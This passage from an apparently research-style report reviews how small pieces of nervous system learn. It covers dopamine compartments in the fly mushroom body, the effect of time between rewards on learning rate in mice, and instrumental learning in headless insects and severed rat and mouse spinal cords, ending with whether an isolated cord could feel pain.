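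Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015), in *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*, paired an odour with light that activated chosen dopamine neurons and measured the weakening in live flies. Four flashes of a millisecond each, starting 0.2 seconds after the odour, caused long-lasting suppression in the γ1 output neuron. Glenn Turner, one of the researchers, put the average drop in synaptic strength at around 80% in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2015). Even if that figure is approximate, it is a very large change for so few dopamine neurons to cause.

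The change also depended strictly on the order of odour and dopamine, and it affected the response to the paired odour much more than the response to unrelated ones. Similar odours activate some of the same Kenyon cells, and Hige and colleagues found that this overlap determines how much the learning spreads to other odours. If a second odour shared half its Kenyon cells with the first and all the cells contributed equally, weakening the first odour's synapses by 80% would cut the response to the second by about 40%.

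Dopamine's effects also stayed within compartments. *Dopaminergic mechanism underlying reward-encoding of punishment omission during reversal learning in Drosophila* reports a test of this in the compartments that receive reward signals. Shining light on one type of dopamine neuron for three seconds while the fly smelled an odour reduced one output neuron's later response but did not affect a neighbouring neuron's.

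### Light in place of punishment

Claridge-Chang, Roorda and colleagues (2009), in *Writing Memories with Light-Addressable Reinforcement Circuitry*, asked which dopamine neurons can replace a real punishment. They bred flies whose dopamine neurons contained a channel that let light activate them. A camera tracked each fly as it walked in a small chamber with a different odour at each end. Whenever the fly entered one of the odours, light switched the neurons on, and the fly came to prefer the other. A strain without the channel in one cluster of dopamine neurons formed no memory. By comparing strains, the researchers traced the effect to the PPL1 cluster, which has 12 cells in a brain of about 100,000 neurons (the total is from Animal Ethics' *Invertebrate sentience*).

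Together, those 12 cells serve several compartments. Aso and Rubin (2016), in *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*, activated one or two types of dopamine neuron at a time. They put about 20 female flies into a round arena ten centimetres across and gave them an odour for a minute, with thirty one-second pulses of red light. To test the flies, they sent that odour into two quarters of the arena and a second odour into the other two. The score was the number of flies in the trained odour minus the number in the other, divided by the total. With 5 flies in the trained odour and 15 in the other, the score would be −0.5. They swapped the odours for other groups, so a natural preference for one odour could not produce the result.

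Activating the γ1pedc neurons produced strong avoidance after one session. Control flies, which lacked part of the genetic system that makes the neurons respond to light, scored close to zero. To test longer-lasting memory, Aso and Rubin gave flies ten sessions with 15-minute breaks and tested them one or four days later. The table shows the three sets of neurons that caused avoidance.

| Dopamine neurons activated | Cells per side | Right after one session | One day after ten sessions | Four days after ten sessions |
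|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ1pedc | 1–2 | Strong avoidance | Avoidance | No memory |
| γ2α′1 and α′2α2 together | 2 | Avoidance | Avoidance | Avoidance |
| α3 | 1 | Barely detectable | Avoidance | Avoidance |

The number of dopamine neurons in a compartment doesn't predict how fast it learns or how long the memory lasts. The γ1pedc and α3 compartments each depend on one or two of these neurons per side, yet γ1pedc learned at once and forgot within days, while α3 needed repetition and then kept the memory. The β1 compartment has four to six reward neurons per side, but on their own they produced only a weak memory. Aso and Rubin concluded that a memory's stability depends on the compartment, not the training schedule. They didn't know what made the compartments differ, but nitric oxide may be part of the answer. In *Nitric oxide acts as a cotransmitter in a subset of dopaminergic neurons*, Aso,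 Ray and colleagues (2019) found that some of these neurons release it as well as dopamine, which helps to vary how memories form and fade.

Aso and Rubin combined two types of neuron in three of the six sets they compared, because one type alone gave too weak a memory. For the set in the second row of the table, neither type produced a four-day memory by itself.

Aso and Rubin also varied the timing of the light pulses relative to the odour. If the γ1pedc neurons fired within about 30 seconds after the start of a ten-second odour, flies later avoided the odour. If the neurons fired 20 to 60 seconds before the odour, flies became attracted to it, as if it meant that a punishment had ended. Activating the same neurons a few minutes after training, with no odour present, almost eliminated the avoidance. One type of neuron can establish a memory, reverse its sign or remove it, depending on the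 activity of the Kenyon cells and its timing.

Light is an artificial stimulus, and a real shock activates a more complicated pattern of dopamine neurons. In *Three Dopamine Pathways Induce Aversive Odor Memories with Different Stability*, Aso, Herb and colleagues (2012) blocked each of three dopamine pathways in turn while flies learned from shocks. All three contributed part of the shock memory. In nature, a fly's memory of one bad event probably consists of several smaller memories, stored in different compartments and fading at different rates.

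### How compartments influence one another

Separate memories of one odour can conflict. Aso and Rubin activated the dopamine neurons of γ1pedc, which cause avoidance, together with those of α1, which cause attraction, while flies smelled a single odour. The flies strongly avoided the odour right after training but approached it a day later. The simplest explanation is that both memories formed at once and the aversive one faded first.

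The strong avoidance in the first test suggests that γ1pedc suppresses the other compartments, since simply adding their effects together should have given a middling score. The output neuron of γ1pedc does connect to α1. According to *Visualization of learning-induced synaptic plasticity in output neurons*, a computer model with similar connections can produce a prediction error. In the model, the output neuron of γ1pedc inhibits another output neuron, which excites dopamine neurons. As the odour becomes a better predictor, the dopamine signal changes and learning levels off.

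The connections also affect how long-term memories form. After repeated training, feedback from the output neuron of γ1pedc changes the activity of the dopamine neurons that serve α3 and α′2α2, which promotes lasting memory there. Aso and Rubin bypassed this feedback by using light to activate the α3 dopamine neurons directly. Their experiment shows that α3 can store a memory when the light causes no dopamine release in γ1pedc, but in a normal fly the fast compartment seems to help train the slow one.

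The newest evidence, from *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations* (Toshima, Behrad and colleagues, 2026), makes the single-neuron result look less simple. Toshima and colleagues worked with larvae, whose mushroom bodies are smaller than those of adult flies. They used light to activate three types of dopamine neuron, one at a time, and all three seemed to produce a punishment memory. The memory score compares larvae that received an odour and the light together with larvae that received them at separate times. Each group also had its own controls, which went through the same training but lacked part of the genetic equipment for light activation. The larvae that received the odour and light together liked the odour no less than their controls did, while those that received them separately liked it more than theirs. Activating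 a single neuron had therefore taught the larvae that an odour presented apart from the light was safe. Only activating a combination of neurons also taught them that an odour presented with the light was dangerous.

These effects were small, and the researchers found them by pooling their experiments afterwards. Still, they raise a doubt about the adult experiments, because Aso and Rubin's score would be the same whether flies had learned to dislike the trained odour or to like the other one. Recordings by Hige and colleagues suggest that adults do learn something about the punished odour itself, since the weakened synapses were the ones that had carried that odour's signal. It is harder to say how much of the avoidance comes from each kind of learning.

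### What the compartment has learned and what the fly has learned

The synaptic change does not need a behaving animal. *Pairing-Dependent Plasticity in a Dissected Fly Brain Is Input-Specific* reports it in a brain removed from the fly, although the change required the fly to have slept the night before. In *Circuits for integrating learned and innate valences in the insect brain*, young larvae were held still while an odour was paired with activation of neurons that act as a punishment. One output neuron then responded less to that odour on average, though individual larvae varied a good deal.

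By a modest standard, the compartment learns. It responds differently to a particular input because that input once came with a reinforcement signal, and the difference lasts. One or two dopamine neurons per side can supply that signal. However, even the dissected preparation was a whole brain. Nobody in these studies cut out a compartment and trained it alone, which is the experiment DanielLC wanted to see.

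*Mushroom body efferent neurons responsible for aversive olfactory memory retrieval in Drosophila* describes a group of output neurons that flies need to act on a shock memory but not to form or consolidate it. So a fly can have a memory in its mushroom body without showing it in its behaviour. *Prior experience conditionally inhibits the expression of new learning in Drosophila* similarly reports that, in flies that had come to avoid an odour after smelling it repeatedly, blocking the output neurons of either α3 or γ2α′1 abolished the avoidance, even when they were blocked only during the test.

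Larvae can also withhold learned avoidance when there is nothing to escape from. Toshima and colleagues trained them with bitter quinine, and the larvae avoided the trained odour only if quinine was present during the test. Similarly, with two of the three dopamine neurons, the memory appeared only if the same neuron was active again during the test. But when the researchers used a different light-sensitive channel, the memory also appeared in darkness, so this requirement may depend partly on the method.

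It is also hard to say that γ1pedc has learned that an odour is *bad*. Learning only weakens certain synapses in the compartment. The same change makes a fly avoid an odour if it happens in γ1pedc and approach it if it happens in a compartment whose output neuron drives flies away. DanielLC raised the same problem about reading a program's output. Evolution has fixed the wiring, so there does seem to be a correct way to read each output neuron, as there is for a slug's feeding ganglia. But circuits outside the compartment determine that reading, and the same synapses could mean the opposite if the compartment were moved elsewhere in the brain.

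The fly's compartments also differ from the slug's isolated feeding ganglia in how they were trained. The ganglia received their reward for what they did, which is instrumental conditioning. In Aso and Rubin's experiment, the dopamine came with an odour regardless of what the output neuron or the fly was doing, which is classical conditioning. Claridge-Chang and colleagues made the light depend on where the fly walked, but an odour always accompanied the light, so the fly needed only to connect the odour with the dopamine. If pain is whatever makes an animal stop trying something, as DanielLC proposed, then a compartment that only links an odour to dopamine doesn't yet meet his criterion.

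The α1 compartment comes closest to controlling its own reinforcement signal, because its output neuron appears to connect back to the dopamine neurons that serve it. Flies need this loop to form long-term memories of nutritious food. A patch of striatum probably influences its own reinforcement signal only to a limited extent. The α1 compartment still depends on the fly to find and eat the sugar.

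## Mice that learn from few rewards

A region may also get few signals because they seldom arrive. Mice seem to learn more from each reward when rewards come further apart, and over a wide range of intervals this makes up for the smaller number of rewards. With a constant learning rate, a region that seldom got signals would change more slowly.

### A tenth of the rewards in the same training time

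In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone. The tone lasted a quarter of a second, and the sugar water came one second after it ended. Nineteen of the mice had about 60 seconds between trials, which allowed 50 trials in a daily session of about an hour. Another 19 had about 600 seconds between trials, which allowed only six in a session of similar length.

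Mice that have learned what the tone means start licking before the sugar water arrives. The researchers used a running total of these early licks to estimate when each mouse had learned. The 60-second group needed 94 trials on average, and the 600-second group needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took roughly an hour and a half of training, so taking away nine out of ten rewards made no detectable difference to how long the mice took to learn.

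Psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that spreading lessons out makes each one more effective. But the size of the effect that Burke, Jeong and colleagues (2023) first reported in their preprint, *Few-shot learning*, was a surprise. Their theory predicted it, but Vijay Namboodiri, the senior researcher, told PsyPost that the team had expected its first experiments to prove the prediction wrong.

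The researchers used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of some of the mice. A dopamine response to the tone emerged after an average of 36 trials in the 60-second group and 3.6 in the 600-second group, well before the early licking in both groups. These averages come from only five and seven mice, respectively. The researchers recorded dopamine without manipulating it, so these results don't establish that dopamine sets the speed of learning.

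Spacing trials out changes other things besides the interval, and Burke and colleagues tested several of them:

- Mice with six trials a day might be thirstier, or benefit from more nights of sleep per trial. But mice that had six trials a day at 60-second intervals learned no faster per trial than the original 60-second group.
- Long waits might teach a mouse that the chamber itself doesn't predict sugar water, which would make the tone stand out. Keeping mice in the chamber for 55 minutes after their six closely spaced trials didn't significantly help.
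- Frequent tones might be less noticeable. When the researchers played a different tone about once a minute during the long waits, the mice still learned in nine trials.
- Frequent rewards of any kind might slow learning. Mice that got two unannounced drops of chocolate milk during each long wait needed 12 trials, slightly more than the 600-second group but far fewer than the 27 expected if the milk had counted fully as a reward.

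Punishment gave a similar result over a narrower range of intervals. Mice heard a 15-second tone and got a mild foot shock two seconds after it ended. One group got a shock about every 45 seconds and another about every 136 seconds. The second group began to freeze at the tone after about a third as many shocks, and the total training time before freezing began did not differ detectably between the groups. The groups had only eight and seven mice, and nobody tested a tenfold difference in intervals.

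### What a fixed learning rate predicts

Suppose that the learning rate α in the prediction-error formula is fixed, that each reward counts as 1, and that the mouse starts with no expectation. Its expectation after n rewards is then

V = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If α is 1%, ten rewards bring the expectation to 9.6% and one brings it to 1%, so a tenth of the rewards gives about a tenth of the early learning. The ratio shrinks later because the expectation levels off, with 300 rewards giving 95% and 30 giving 26%. If α instead rises in proportion to the interval, a mouse with a tenth of the rewards learns about as much in the same time, even at the start.

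The table compares both predictions with the five groups that Burke and colleagues trained at different intervals. Both predictions start from the 94 trials of the 60-second group. The time between rewards is about four seconds longer than the interval between trials, because it includes the trial and a few seconds for drinking.

| Interval between trials | Mice | Trials to learn, fixed rate | Trials to learn, rate proportional to interval | Trials the mice needed |
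|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6 | 94 | 176 | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 19 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| 300 seconds | 6 | 94 | 20 | 16.7 |
| 600 seconds | 19 | 94 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 3,600 seconds | 5 | 94 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

The fixed rate fails badly. The proportional rate does well for waits of up to 600 seconds between trials, a twentyfold range, but mice that waited an hour needed about twice as many trials as it predicts. They learned more from each reward than any other group, but not enough to make up for the longer wait.

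The averages exclude three mice that never learned, two of them from the 60-second group. Including them would presumably have made frequent rewards look even less efficient. The researchers knew which group each mouse was in while they collected and analysed the data, though equipment detected the licks automatically.

### The older ratio rule

Rate Estimation Theory, an older account that Gallistel and Gibbon developed in 2000, also connects the speed of learning with the time between rewards, but adds the delay between the cue and the reward. Gershman (2025), in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, contrasts it with the associative view of classical conditioning. On the associative view, a cue and a reward that come close together in time form a link, and the animal's response reflects the strength of that link. On Gallistel and Gibbon's view, animals learn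 how events are distributed in time. They estimate how often rewards come overall and how often they come during the cue, and they respond to the cue when the second rate is clearly higher.

If C is the average time between rewards and T is the time from the start of the cue to the reward, the cue multiplies the expected rate of reward by C/T. According to Balsam, Drew and Gallistel (2010), in *Time and Associative Learning*, animals learn at a speed proportional to how informative the cue is in this sense. The number of rewards they need is then

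N = k × T/C

where k is a constant for the species and procedure. Doubling the time between rewards halves the number needed, but doubling the delay as well cancels the benefit.

The first evidence came from pigeons learning to peck at a lit key before food arrived. *Information, certainty, and learning* (Harris and Gallistel, 2026) describes a 1981 analysis by Gibbon and Balsam that combined data from 41 groups of birds with data from 11 other experiments. When C/T was above about 4, the number of rewards the birds needed to learn was almost exactly inversely proportional to C/T.

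In the mouse experiments on reward, T was always 1.25 seconds, so the ratio rule and a rule based on the interval alone predict nearly the same results. They would come apart if the delay changed too. The last row of this table describes an experiment that Burke and colleagues did not run, with a tenfold longer delay:

| Tone to reward (T) | Between rewards (C) | C/T | Trials needed, ratio rule | Trials needed, interval alone |
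|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 seconds | 64 seconds | 51 | 94 (measured) | 94 (measured) |
| 1.25 seconds | 604 seconds | 483 | 10 | 10 |
| 12.5 seconds | 616 seconds | 49 | 98 | 10 |

They also separated the two rules by leaving out rewards. Ten mice heard the tone about once a minute but got sugar water after only half of the tones. This doubled both the average time between rewards and the time spent waiting after tones per reward, so the ratio stayed the same. Under a rule based on that ratio, these mice should have needed as many rewards as the 60-second group, but those that learned needed only 45. When only a tenth of the tones led to a reward, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four in the 600-second group.

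Judged by their licking, two of the ten mice on half rewards never learned, and the others ended up licking less than half as much as the 60-second group. Those two still developed a dopamine response to the tone, so they had evidently learned something that their behaviour didn't show.

Harris and Gallistel found better support for the ratio in rats. They trained 14 groups to expect food when a light came on, varying the delay before the food (T) and the time between rewards (C) so that C/T ranged from 1.5 to 300. This ratio predicted how many trials the rats needed to learn, and once the researchers accounted for it, neither time had a detectable effect. However, C and C/T rose and fell together across most groups, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

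The effect was also weaker than in pigeons. Based on the trend across all 14 groups, a tenfold higher ratio cuts the number of trials to between a fifth and a quarter, depending on how the researchers defined learning, not to a tenth. The effect was weaker mainly because of the four groups with the highest ratios. Harris and Gallistel suspect that these rats were slow to find their first few pellets because they had not practiced fetching food from the dispenser. In a separate experiment, untrained rats typically took 39 seconds to reach the first pellet. A delay that long would reduce a ratio of 300 to about 80. When Harris and Gallistel left out those four groups, the trend was closer to the one in pigeons.

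Other studies of rats and mice have produced conflicting results about the ratio. *Cue duration determines response rate but not rate of acquisition* compared cues lasting 10 and 40 seconds on average in mice. The ratio rule predicts faster learning about the short cue, but cue length changed only how much the mice responded. Harris and Gallistel think the results conflict partly because studies measure different things. In their rats, the ratio determined when responding began, while the delay alone determined how strong it eventually became.

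It is still unclear how much the delay matters, and the answer may differ between procedures. For a region that gets few signals, it is more important that the amount learned per reward is not fixed in either account.

### Why a rare reward might teach more

Burke and colleagues explain their result with a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency of causal relations), in which learning works backwards. When a reward arrives, the mouse looks back and updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before a reward. To predict rewards from tones, it then has to turn that estimate round using Bayes' rule:

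P(reward after tone) = P(tone before reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

The overall rates of rewards and tones can be updated continuously, but the backward-looking estimate changes only when a reward comes. For the calculation to work in a changing world, all its terms should cover the same stretch of the past. So if the mouse gets a tenth as many rewards, each one has to count about ten times as much.

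*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, from the same research group, gives a related reason for matching memory to the pace of events: an animal that forgets too quickly can't identify a cause that came long before its reward, while one that remembers for too long will see connections that aren't there.

The exact formula for the learning rate in ANCCR is

α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(I/dt)

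where I is the time between rewards, dt is the length of one time step, and α₀ is a small learning rate that applies at every step. With the values that best fit the mice, α comes to 1.3% in the 60-second group, 11% in the 600-second group and 51% in the 3,600-second group. The last step is a 4.5-fold rise for a sixfold longer interval, because no learning rate can exceed 100%. The model therefore expects some of the shortfall at one-hour intervals, though the mice fell further short than this.

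The experiments are stronger evidence against a fixed learning rate than for ANCCR. A standard prediction-error model couldn't reproduce the results, even when the waiting period could acquire its own value. But when the researchers added a learning rate that grew with the interval, the model fitted the behaviour nearly as well as ANCCR did. They consider this addition arbitrary, since nothing in the standard model requires it, and the modified model still got the size of the dopamine responses wrong. In another experiment, mice licked less at a cue, and released less dopamine, when extra rewards came unannounced, but not when another cue announced them. This difference is hard to explain with ANCCR, but prediction-error models can explain it if they represent the waiting period suitably.

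### From a whole mouse to one region

All of these experiments trained whole animals, so applying the results to a region that gets few signals is an inference. It is most plausible when the region's signals are rare because the animal seldom gets rewards. A region might instead miss most of the signals from frequent rewards. If the brain sets one learning rate for every region based on the time between rewards, that region would not learn more from each signal to make up for the ones it missed, because the animal's rewards would still be frequent.

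The chocolate milk presumably released dopamine too, so a synapse sensitive only to the time since the last dopamine burst would have responded to milk and sugar water in the same way. But the mice mostly distinguished between them. This suggests that the adjustment depends on circuits that can tell one reward from another, which a small piece of striatum may not be able to do by itself.

Where the inference does hold, having fewer signals reduces learning less than the simple three-factor rule implies. In the invented example at the start of the report, a region changed by 0.5 in an hour with ten signals and by 0.05 with one. Burke and colleagues' fitted trend implies that mice rewarded every six minutes would need about 15 trials to learn. Mice rewarded every hour needed 3.6, so they learned about four times as much from each reward. If synapses followed the same pattern, the region with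 one signal would change by about 0.2.

Mice that learn more from each reward have fewer rewards over which to average out noise. For a cube of mouse striatum 10 micrometres wide, the earlier estimate of random error was 16% for one reward. Averaging would reduce that to about 1.7% over 94 rewards but only to about 5% over nine, which still leaves a usable signal. In whole mice, widely spaced rewards did not make learning more erratic. The 600-second group varied less than the 60-second group, both in how many trials the mice needed and in how much they licked at the end.

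## Learning in a spinal cord cut off from the brain

DanielLC wanted someone to separate a piece of nervous system and then condition it. Researchers had been doing roughly this since 1962, first with headless insects and later with rats and mice whose spinal cords they cut. The part below the cut keeps its sensors and muscles, so an observer can score its responses, but it receives no signals from the brain's dopamine neurons.

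### Headless insects and yoked controls

Each leg-bearing segment of an insect has a ganglion that controls much of the legs' posture by itself. Horridge (1962) reasoned in *Learning of Leg Position by Headless Insects* that lasting changes in posture might also happen in these ganglia. He tested this in *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects* by suspending a headless cockroach or locust and giving one leg regular shocks for as long as the foot hung below a set position. Over about half an hour, the insect held its leg up for longer and longer and received fewer shocks.

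That alone wouldn't establish learning, because shocks might stiffen a muscle or make the animal more active. Horridge therefore added a yoked control, a second insect that got the same shocks at the same moments whatever it did with its leg. If shocks alone make an insect raise its leg, both insects should do so. After 40 to 45 minutes he reconnected the pair so that each insect got shocks only for lowering its own leg. The trained insects received fewer shocks than their partners, especially at the start, and the result was similar when he tested a leg on a different segment.

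In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church pointed out that yoked controls can make an animal seem to have learned when it hasn't, and in 1976 he and a colleague applied the argument to headless cockroaches. In a simple hypothetical case, neither the trained insect's leg nor the yoked insect's leg learns anything. Each shock lifts both legs, and each leg sinks back at a random moment between four and six seconds later. The trained leg triggers a shock as soon as it comes down, about 12 times a minute, so it spends almost no time down. The yoked leg comes down first in about half of these cycles and stays down until the trained leg triggers the next shock, two-thirds of a second later on average. The yoked leg therefore spends about four seconds of every minute down, which makes the trained leg seem to have done better.

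Horridge's retest partly avoids this flaw, because each insect then controlled its own shocks. But Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, found more problems, using cockroaches whose feet hung over a dish of salt water. A trained leg sinks back only slowly, and its starting height strongly affects the results. Raising the water by 3 millimetres increased the time the foot spent in it from 7 to 25 seconds per minute in early training. Cockroaches retested within half an hour got fewer shocks than the first time, but their legs also started higher, which was enough to explain the improvement. When Willner trained cockroaches to lower the leg instead, they were no faster at relearning this 15 minutes later. He also noted that Eisenstein and Cohen had found signs of memory in an isolated segment of cockroach, and very similar signs in segments from which they had removed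 the ganglion.

The other problem was that the yoked cockroaches got worse. For up to an hour, they took more shocks than cockroaches new to the task. A gap between trained and yoked insects in a retest may therefore mean that the yoked ones were impaired, not that the trained ones remembered anything. Willner thought this impairment was the only effect that looked like genuine memory.

Headless cockroaches showed some sign of remembering the correct response very briefly. Those that had just learned to lower a leg took an average of 128 shocks when they had to lift it immediately afterwards, but only 68 after a 15-minute break. Intact insects can remember a maze for weeks. Willner kept an open mind about whether headless cockroaches learn at all, which seems fair.

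### Rats with severed spinal cords

Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, used rats and a measure that avoids Church's problem. They cut the cord in the upper back, which left the lower cord alive but disconnected from the brain. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, describe the method in detail. Each rat rested in a tube with its hind legs hanging free. When one leg extended, an electrode on the paw touched salt solution and closed a circuit, and the rat got a shock to a shin muscle that made the leg bend. For each minute, the researchers calculated

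mean flexion = (60 − seconds in solution) / (number of flexions + 1)

For the two imaginary legs, this gives 4.6 seconds for the trained animal and 8 seconds for the yoked one. The flaw that Church identified now biases the comparison against the trained animal, so it can't produce a false sign of learning.

Over 30 minutes, the trained rats held the leg up for longer and longer, but the yoked rats did not. Rats soon stopped responding to weak shocks, and very strong shocks made the trained rats respond mechanically, much as the imaginary legs do.

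The researchers then added a group of rats that had never had shocks before, and gave every rat shocks that depended on its own leg position. The trained rats relearned faster than the new group learned. The yoked rats failed to learn, even though they pulled the leg up more often than any other rats and so had plenty of opportunities to do so.

Learning also depended on when the shocks started. The rats didn't learn when shocks began and ended 100 milliseconds late. Delaying only the start also disrupted learning, but delaying only the end made no difference. The rats were evidently learning from the start of the shock, as a punishment for extending the leg, and not from the relief when it stopped.

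To find which part of the cord was responsible, the same laboratory later cut it at the fourth lumbar and third sacral segments. The rats could still learn, so a piece of cord about six segments long, disconnected at both ends, is enough. This is very close to the test DanielLC proposed, although the piece still had its nerves to and from the leg.

Six minutes of uncontrollable shock, delivered as about 180 brief shocks at irregular intervals, was enough to prevent learning for up to 48 hours. Shocks to the other leg or the tail were just as effective. Half an hour of controllable shock beforehand protected the rats. The brain normally gives some protection too, through fibres that release serotonin in the cord. Rats that had the shocks before the researchers cut the cord learned normally afterwards, unless they were under anaesthetic during the shocks.

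The researchers compare this impairment to learned helplessness, which DanielLC saw as a problem for his criterion. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, temporarily reverses both. In these rats, the failure to learn occurs in a spinal cord cut off from the brain, so that failure alone is weak evidence of distress.

Some of the memory was outside the cord. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reports that a trained rat's leg stayed up even when researchers numbed the cord, cut the nerve to the leg or removed the whole stretch of cord involved. The posture depended on the junction between nerve and muscle, where training seemed to have increased the number of receptors for acetylcholine, the transmitter that makes muscles contract. Cockroach segments similarly seemed to remember without a ganglion.

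The cord is necessary for this learning. *Instrumental learning within the spinal cord* (Crown, Ferguson and colleagues, 2002), a sequel to the 1998 paper, found that rats couldn't learn if the researchers numbed the cord or cut the nerve beforehand. Untrained rats also couldn't learn a harder version of the task, but rats trained with one leg could learn it with the other, which a change in the trained leg's muscle can't explain.

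### Neurons for acquiring and recalling the response

Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues (*Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation*, 2024) repeated the experiment in mice, in which researchers can use genetic methods to disable one class of neuron at a time. One mouse got a mild shock whenever its leg drooped by a set amount, and its partner got shocks at random times. The researchers swapped the roles a day later. ScienceAlert reports that they then compared six kinds of genetically altered mice to find which neurons were responsible.

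Two classes of neurons mattered most, and both inhibit other neurons. The first makes a protein called Ptf1a and lies towards the back of the cord. Mice needed it to acquire the response. *Two distinct inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall*, a conference abstract (Bichara, 2024), describes recordings from these cells in awake mice. Their activity rose during learning and stayed high, and they seemed to adjust how the cord handled signals from pain fibres so that the relevant signals stood out. But silencing the cells after training did not affect recall.

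Recall depended on neurons towards the front of the cord that make a protein called Engrailed1. When the researchers silenced these neurons the day after training, the mice behaved as though they had never learned. Exciting the same neurons made the leg reach its safe position 80% faster, according to RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*.

Silencing cells during a test can't establish whether they store a memory or only help express it, and the same limit applies to the work on the output neurons of the fly's mushroom body. The result does show that recall a day later requires the cord, which the findings about muscle had left in doubt. Other cells also contribute to learning in the cord. *Spinal microcircuits comprising dI3 interneurons are necessary for motor functional recovery* reports that mice with disabled dI3 interneurons, which combine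 sensory input with signals from the walking circuits, lost the plasticity needed to recover walking after the cord was completely cut.

### Where the reinforcement signal comes from

A severed cord receives no punishment signal from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. In these experiments, sensory nerves from the leg carry the shock signal directly to the cord. Pain fibres there release glutamate, which acts on NMDA receptors. These receptors open only when glutamate arrives while the receiving neuron is already strongly active, so they can detect when two inputs coincide. Grau and colleagues report that AP5, a drug that blocks these receptors, prevented learning, and that larger doses had a larger effect.

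One proposed explanation is that in a trained rat the shock always begins at the same leg position, so signals about that position come to trigger a flexion by themselves. As the leg sinks towards that position, the muscle contracts and slows the fall. In a yoked rat, the shocks arrive at many different positions, so no single position becomes a reliable cue.

This account doesn't need a broadcast chemical. In terms of the three-factor rule, M either arrives through the same fast wiring as the other inputs or is unnecessary as a separate factor. The narrow time window fits this account. Delaying the shock by 100 milliseconds abolished learning in the cord, whereas spines in the striatum still grew when dopamine came a second after the pairings began. But the effect of the delay doesn't cleanly measure how long an eligibility trace lasts, because the leg keeps moving during the delay and the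 shock also becomes linked to less consistent positions.

Slower chemicals affect learning in the cord, but they apparently don't signal that something bad has happened. Controllable shock raised the production of BDNF, a protein that supports synaptic plasticity, and uncontrollable shock lowered it. Yet blocking BDNF before training did not significantly impair learning, and only removed the later benefits, such as the ability to learn the harder task with the other leg.

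The cord may also compute something like a prediction error. It can learn that one stimulus predicts another, and Grau and colleagues found that it learned less about a weak stimulus when a stronger one accompanied it. A prediction-error rule would produce this result because the stronger stimulus would soon predict most of the outcome, but simpler kinds of competition between stimuli could also produce it.

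A part of the nervous system can therefore learn from punishment without dopamine from the brain, provided that a nerve carries the punishment signal to it. Unlike a patch of striatum, the severed cord also has its own evolved standard for what counts as bad, which is painful input from the leg.

### Instrumental learning or an adjusted reflex

The severed cord's learning is instrumental by the definition used so far. Trained and yoked rats received the same shocks, but only the trained rats, whose shocks depended on the position of their own leg, changed how long they held it up. This change also affected their performance in later tests, where conditions were the same for every group.

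However, the cord's learning is narrow. The shock already makes the leg bend, and training prolongs that reflex. Grau and colleagues accept that they can't use the same shock to train a rat to extend the leg, or use a variety of rewards and punishments to train the same movement. They therefore call the learning instrumental but not operant, reserving "operant" for flexible behaviour that isn't a modified reflex. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a 2022 review of animal sentience, adopts the same distinction and reports instrumental learning in severed cords. The dispute lasted so long partly because the two terms were used more loosely.

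Grau and colleagues also suggest that it shouldn't matter whether the rat, gravity or an experimenter moves the leg, as long as the shock always comes at the same position. If they are right, the cord learns that a position predicts a shock, which is classical conditioning, and the experimenter's rule makes this look like learning from consequences. DanielLC's criterion was about an animal that stops *trying* something, which doesn't really fit a leg that gravity pulls down.

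Grau and colleagues reply in their 2024 review that learning in whole animals also builds on existing responses, including when a rat learns to press a lever for food. That is a good reason not to dismiss the cord's learning as fake. But they agree that learning in the cord is more constrained than, for example, learning that depends on the hippocampus. The headless cockroach may be a little more flexible, because it learned either to lift or to lower its leg. Willner was cautious about this result, because the longer shocks that worked best for teaching it to lower the leg also made the leg twitch downwards.

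### Spinal training in people

Very few people have a spinal cord completely cut off from the brain, and Gill (2018) points out that injuries diagnosed as complete probably leave some connections intact. Human studies therefore can't show conclusively what an isolated cord learns, but they are relevant to whether the cord can retain changes produced by training.

The best-known method trains the H-reflex, an electrically triggered version of the reflex that contracts a stretched muscle. The neuroscientist Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues gave monkeys fruit juice for making this reflex larger or smaller. The change remained after the researchers cut the spinal cord above the circuit that produces the reflex. The monkeys needed their brains to connect the reflex with the juice, but the training had changed the cord.

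Similar training improves walking in people with incomplete injuries, and the benefit lasts for months, according to evidence cited in *Neuroplasticity in Spinal Circuits Mediated by Sexual Experience and Cerebellar Lobules* (2026). *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* (2026) adds that repeatedly pairing signals from the brain with activity in motor neurons can improve arm movements after an injury. However, *Disuse plasticity limits spinal cord injury recovery* (Morioka, Tazoe and colleagues, 2025) points to plastic changes that come with disuse as an obstacle to recovery.

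Uninjured cords seem to change during learning too. *Spine-prints* (2026) cites studies that scanned the brain and cord together while people learned movement sequences, and found changes related to learning in both. It also cites evidence that seeing someone else in pain can evoke responses in the cord similar to those from one's own pain. Since the sight of another person reaches the cord through the brain, activity in a connected cord can't be assumed to originate there.

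### Whether the isolated cord feels anything

Most researchers assume that a severed cord feels nothing, and few argue the point at length. Grau and colleagues say in a single sentence that the rats "perceive no pain" because the fibres that run up to the brain are gone. Elsewhere in the paper they write that an animal may "directly perceive" its control over a shock, but they mean only that early sensory circuits detect the relation.

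People with comparable injuries report feeling nothing when something painful happens to their legs, which supports the first claim. But those reports come from the brain, so they would be the same even if the cord below the injury had experiences of its own. The missing fibres are strong evidence that the rat's brain feels no pain from the shock, but they give no reason to think that the cord feels none. The argument doesn't rule out pain in a whole insect, because its nerves still reach its brain.

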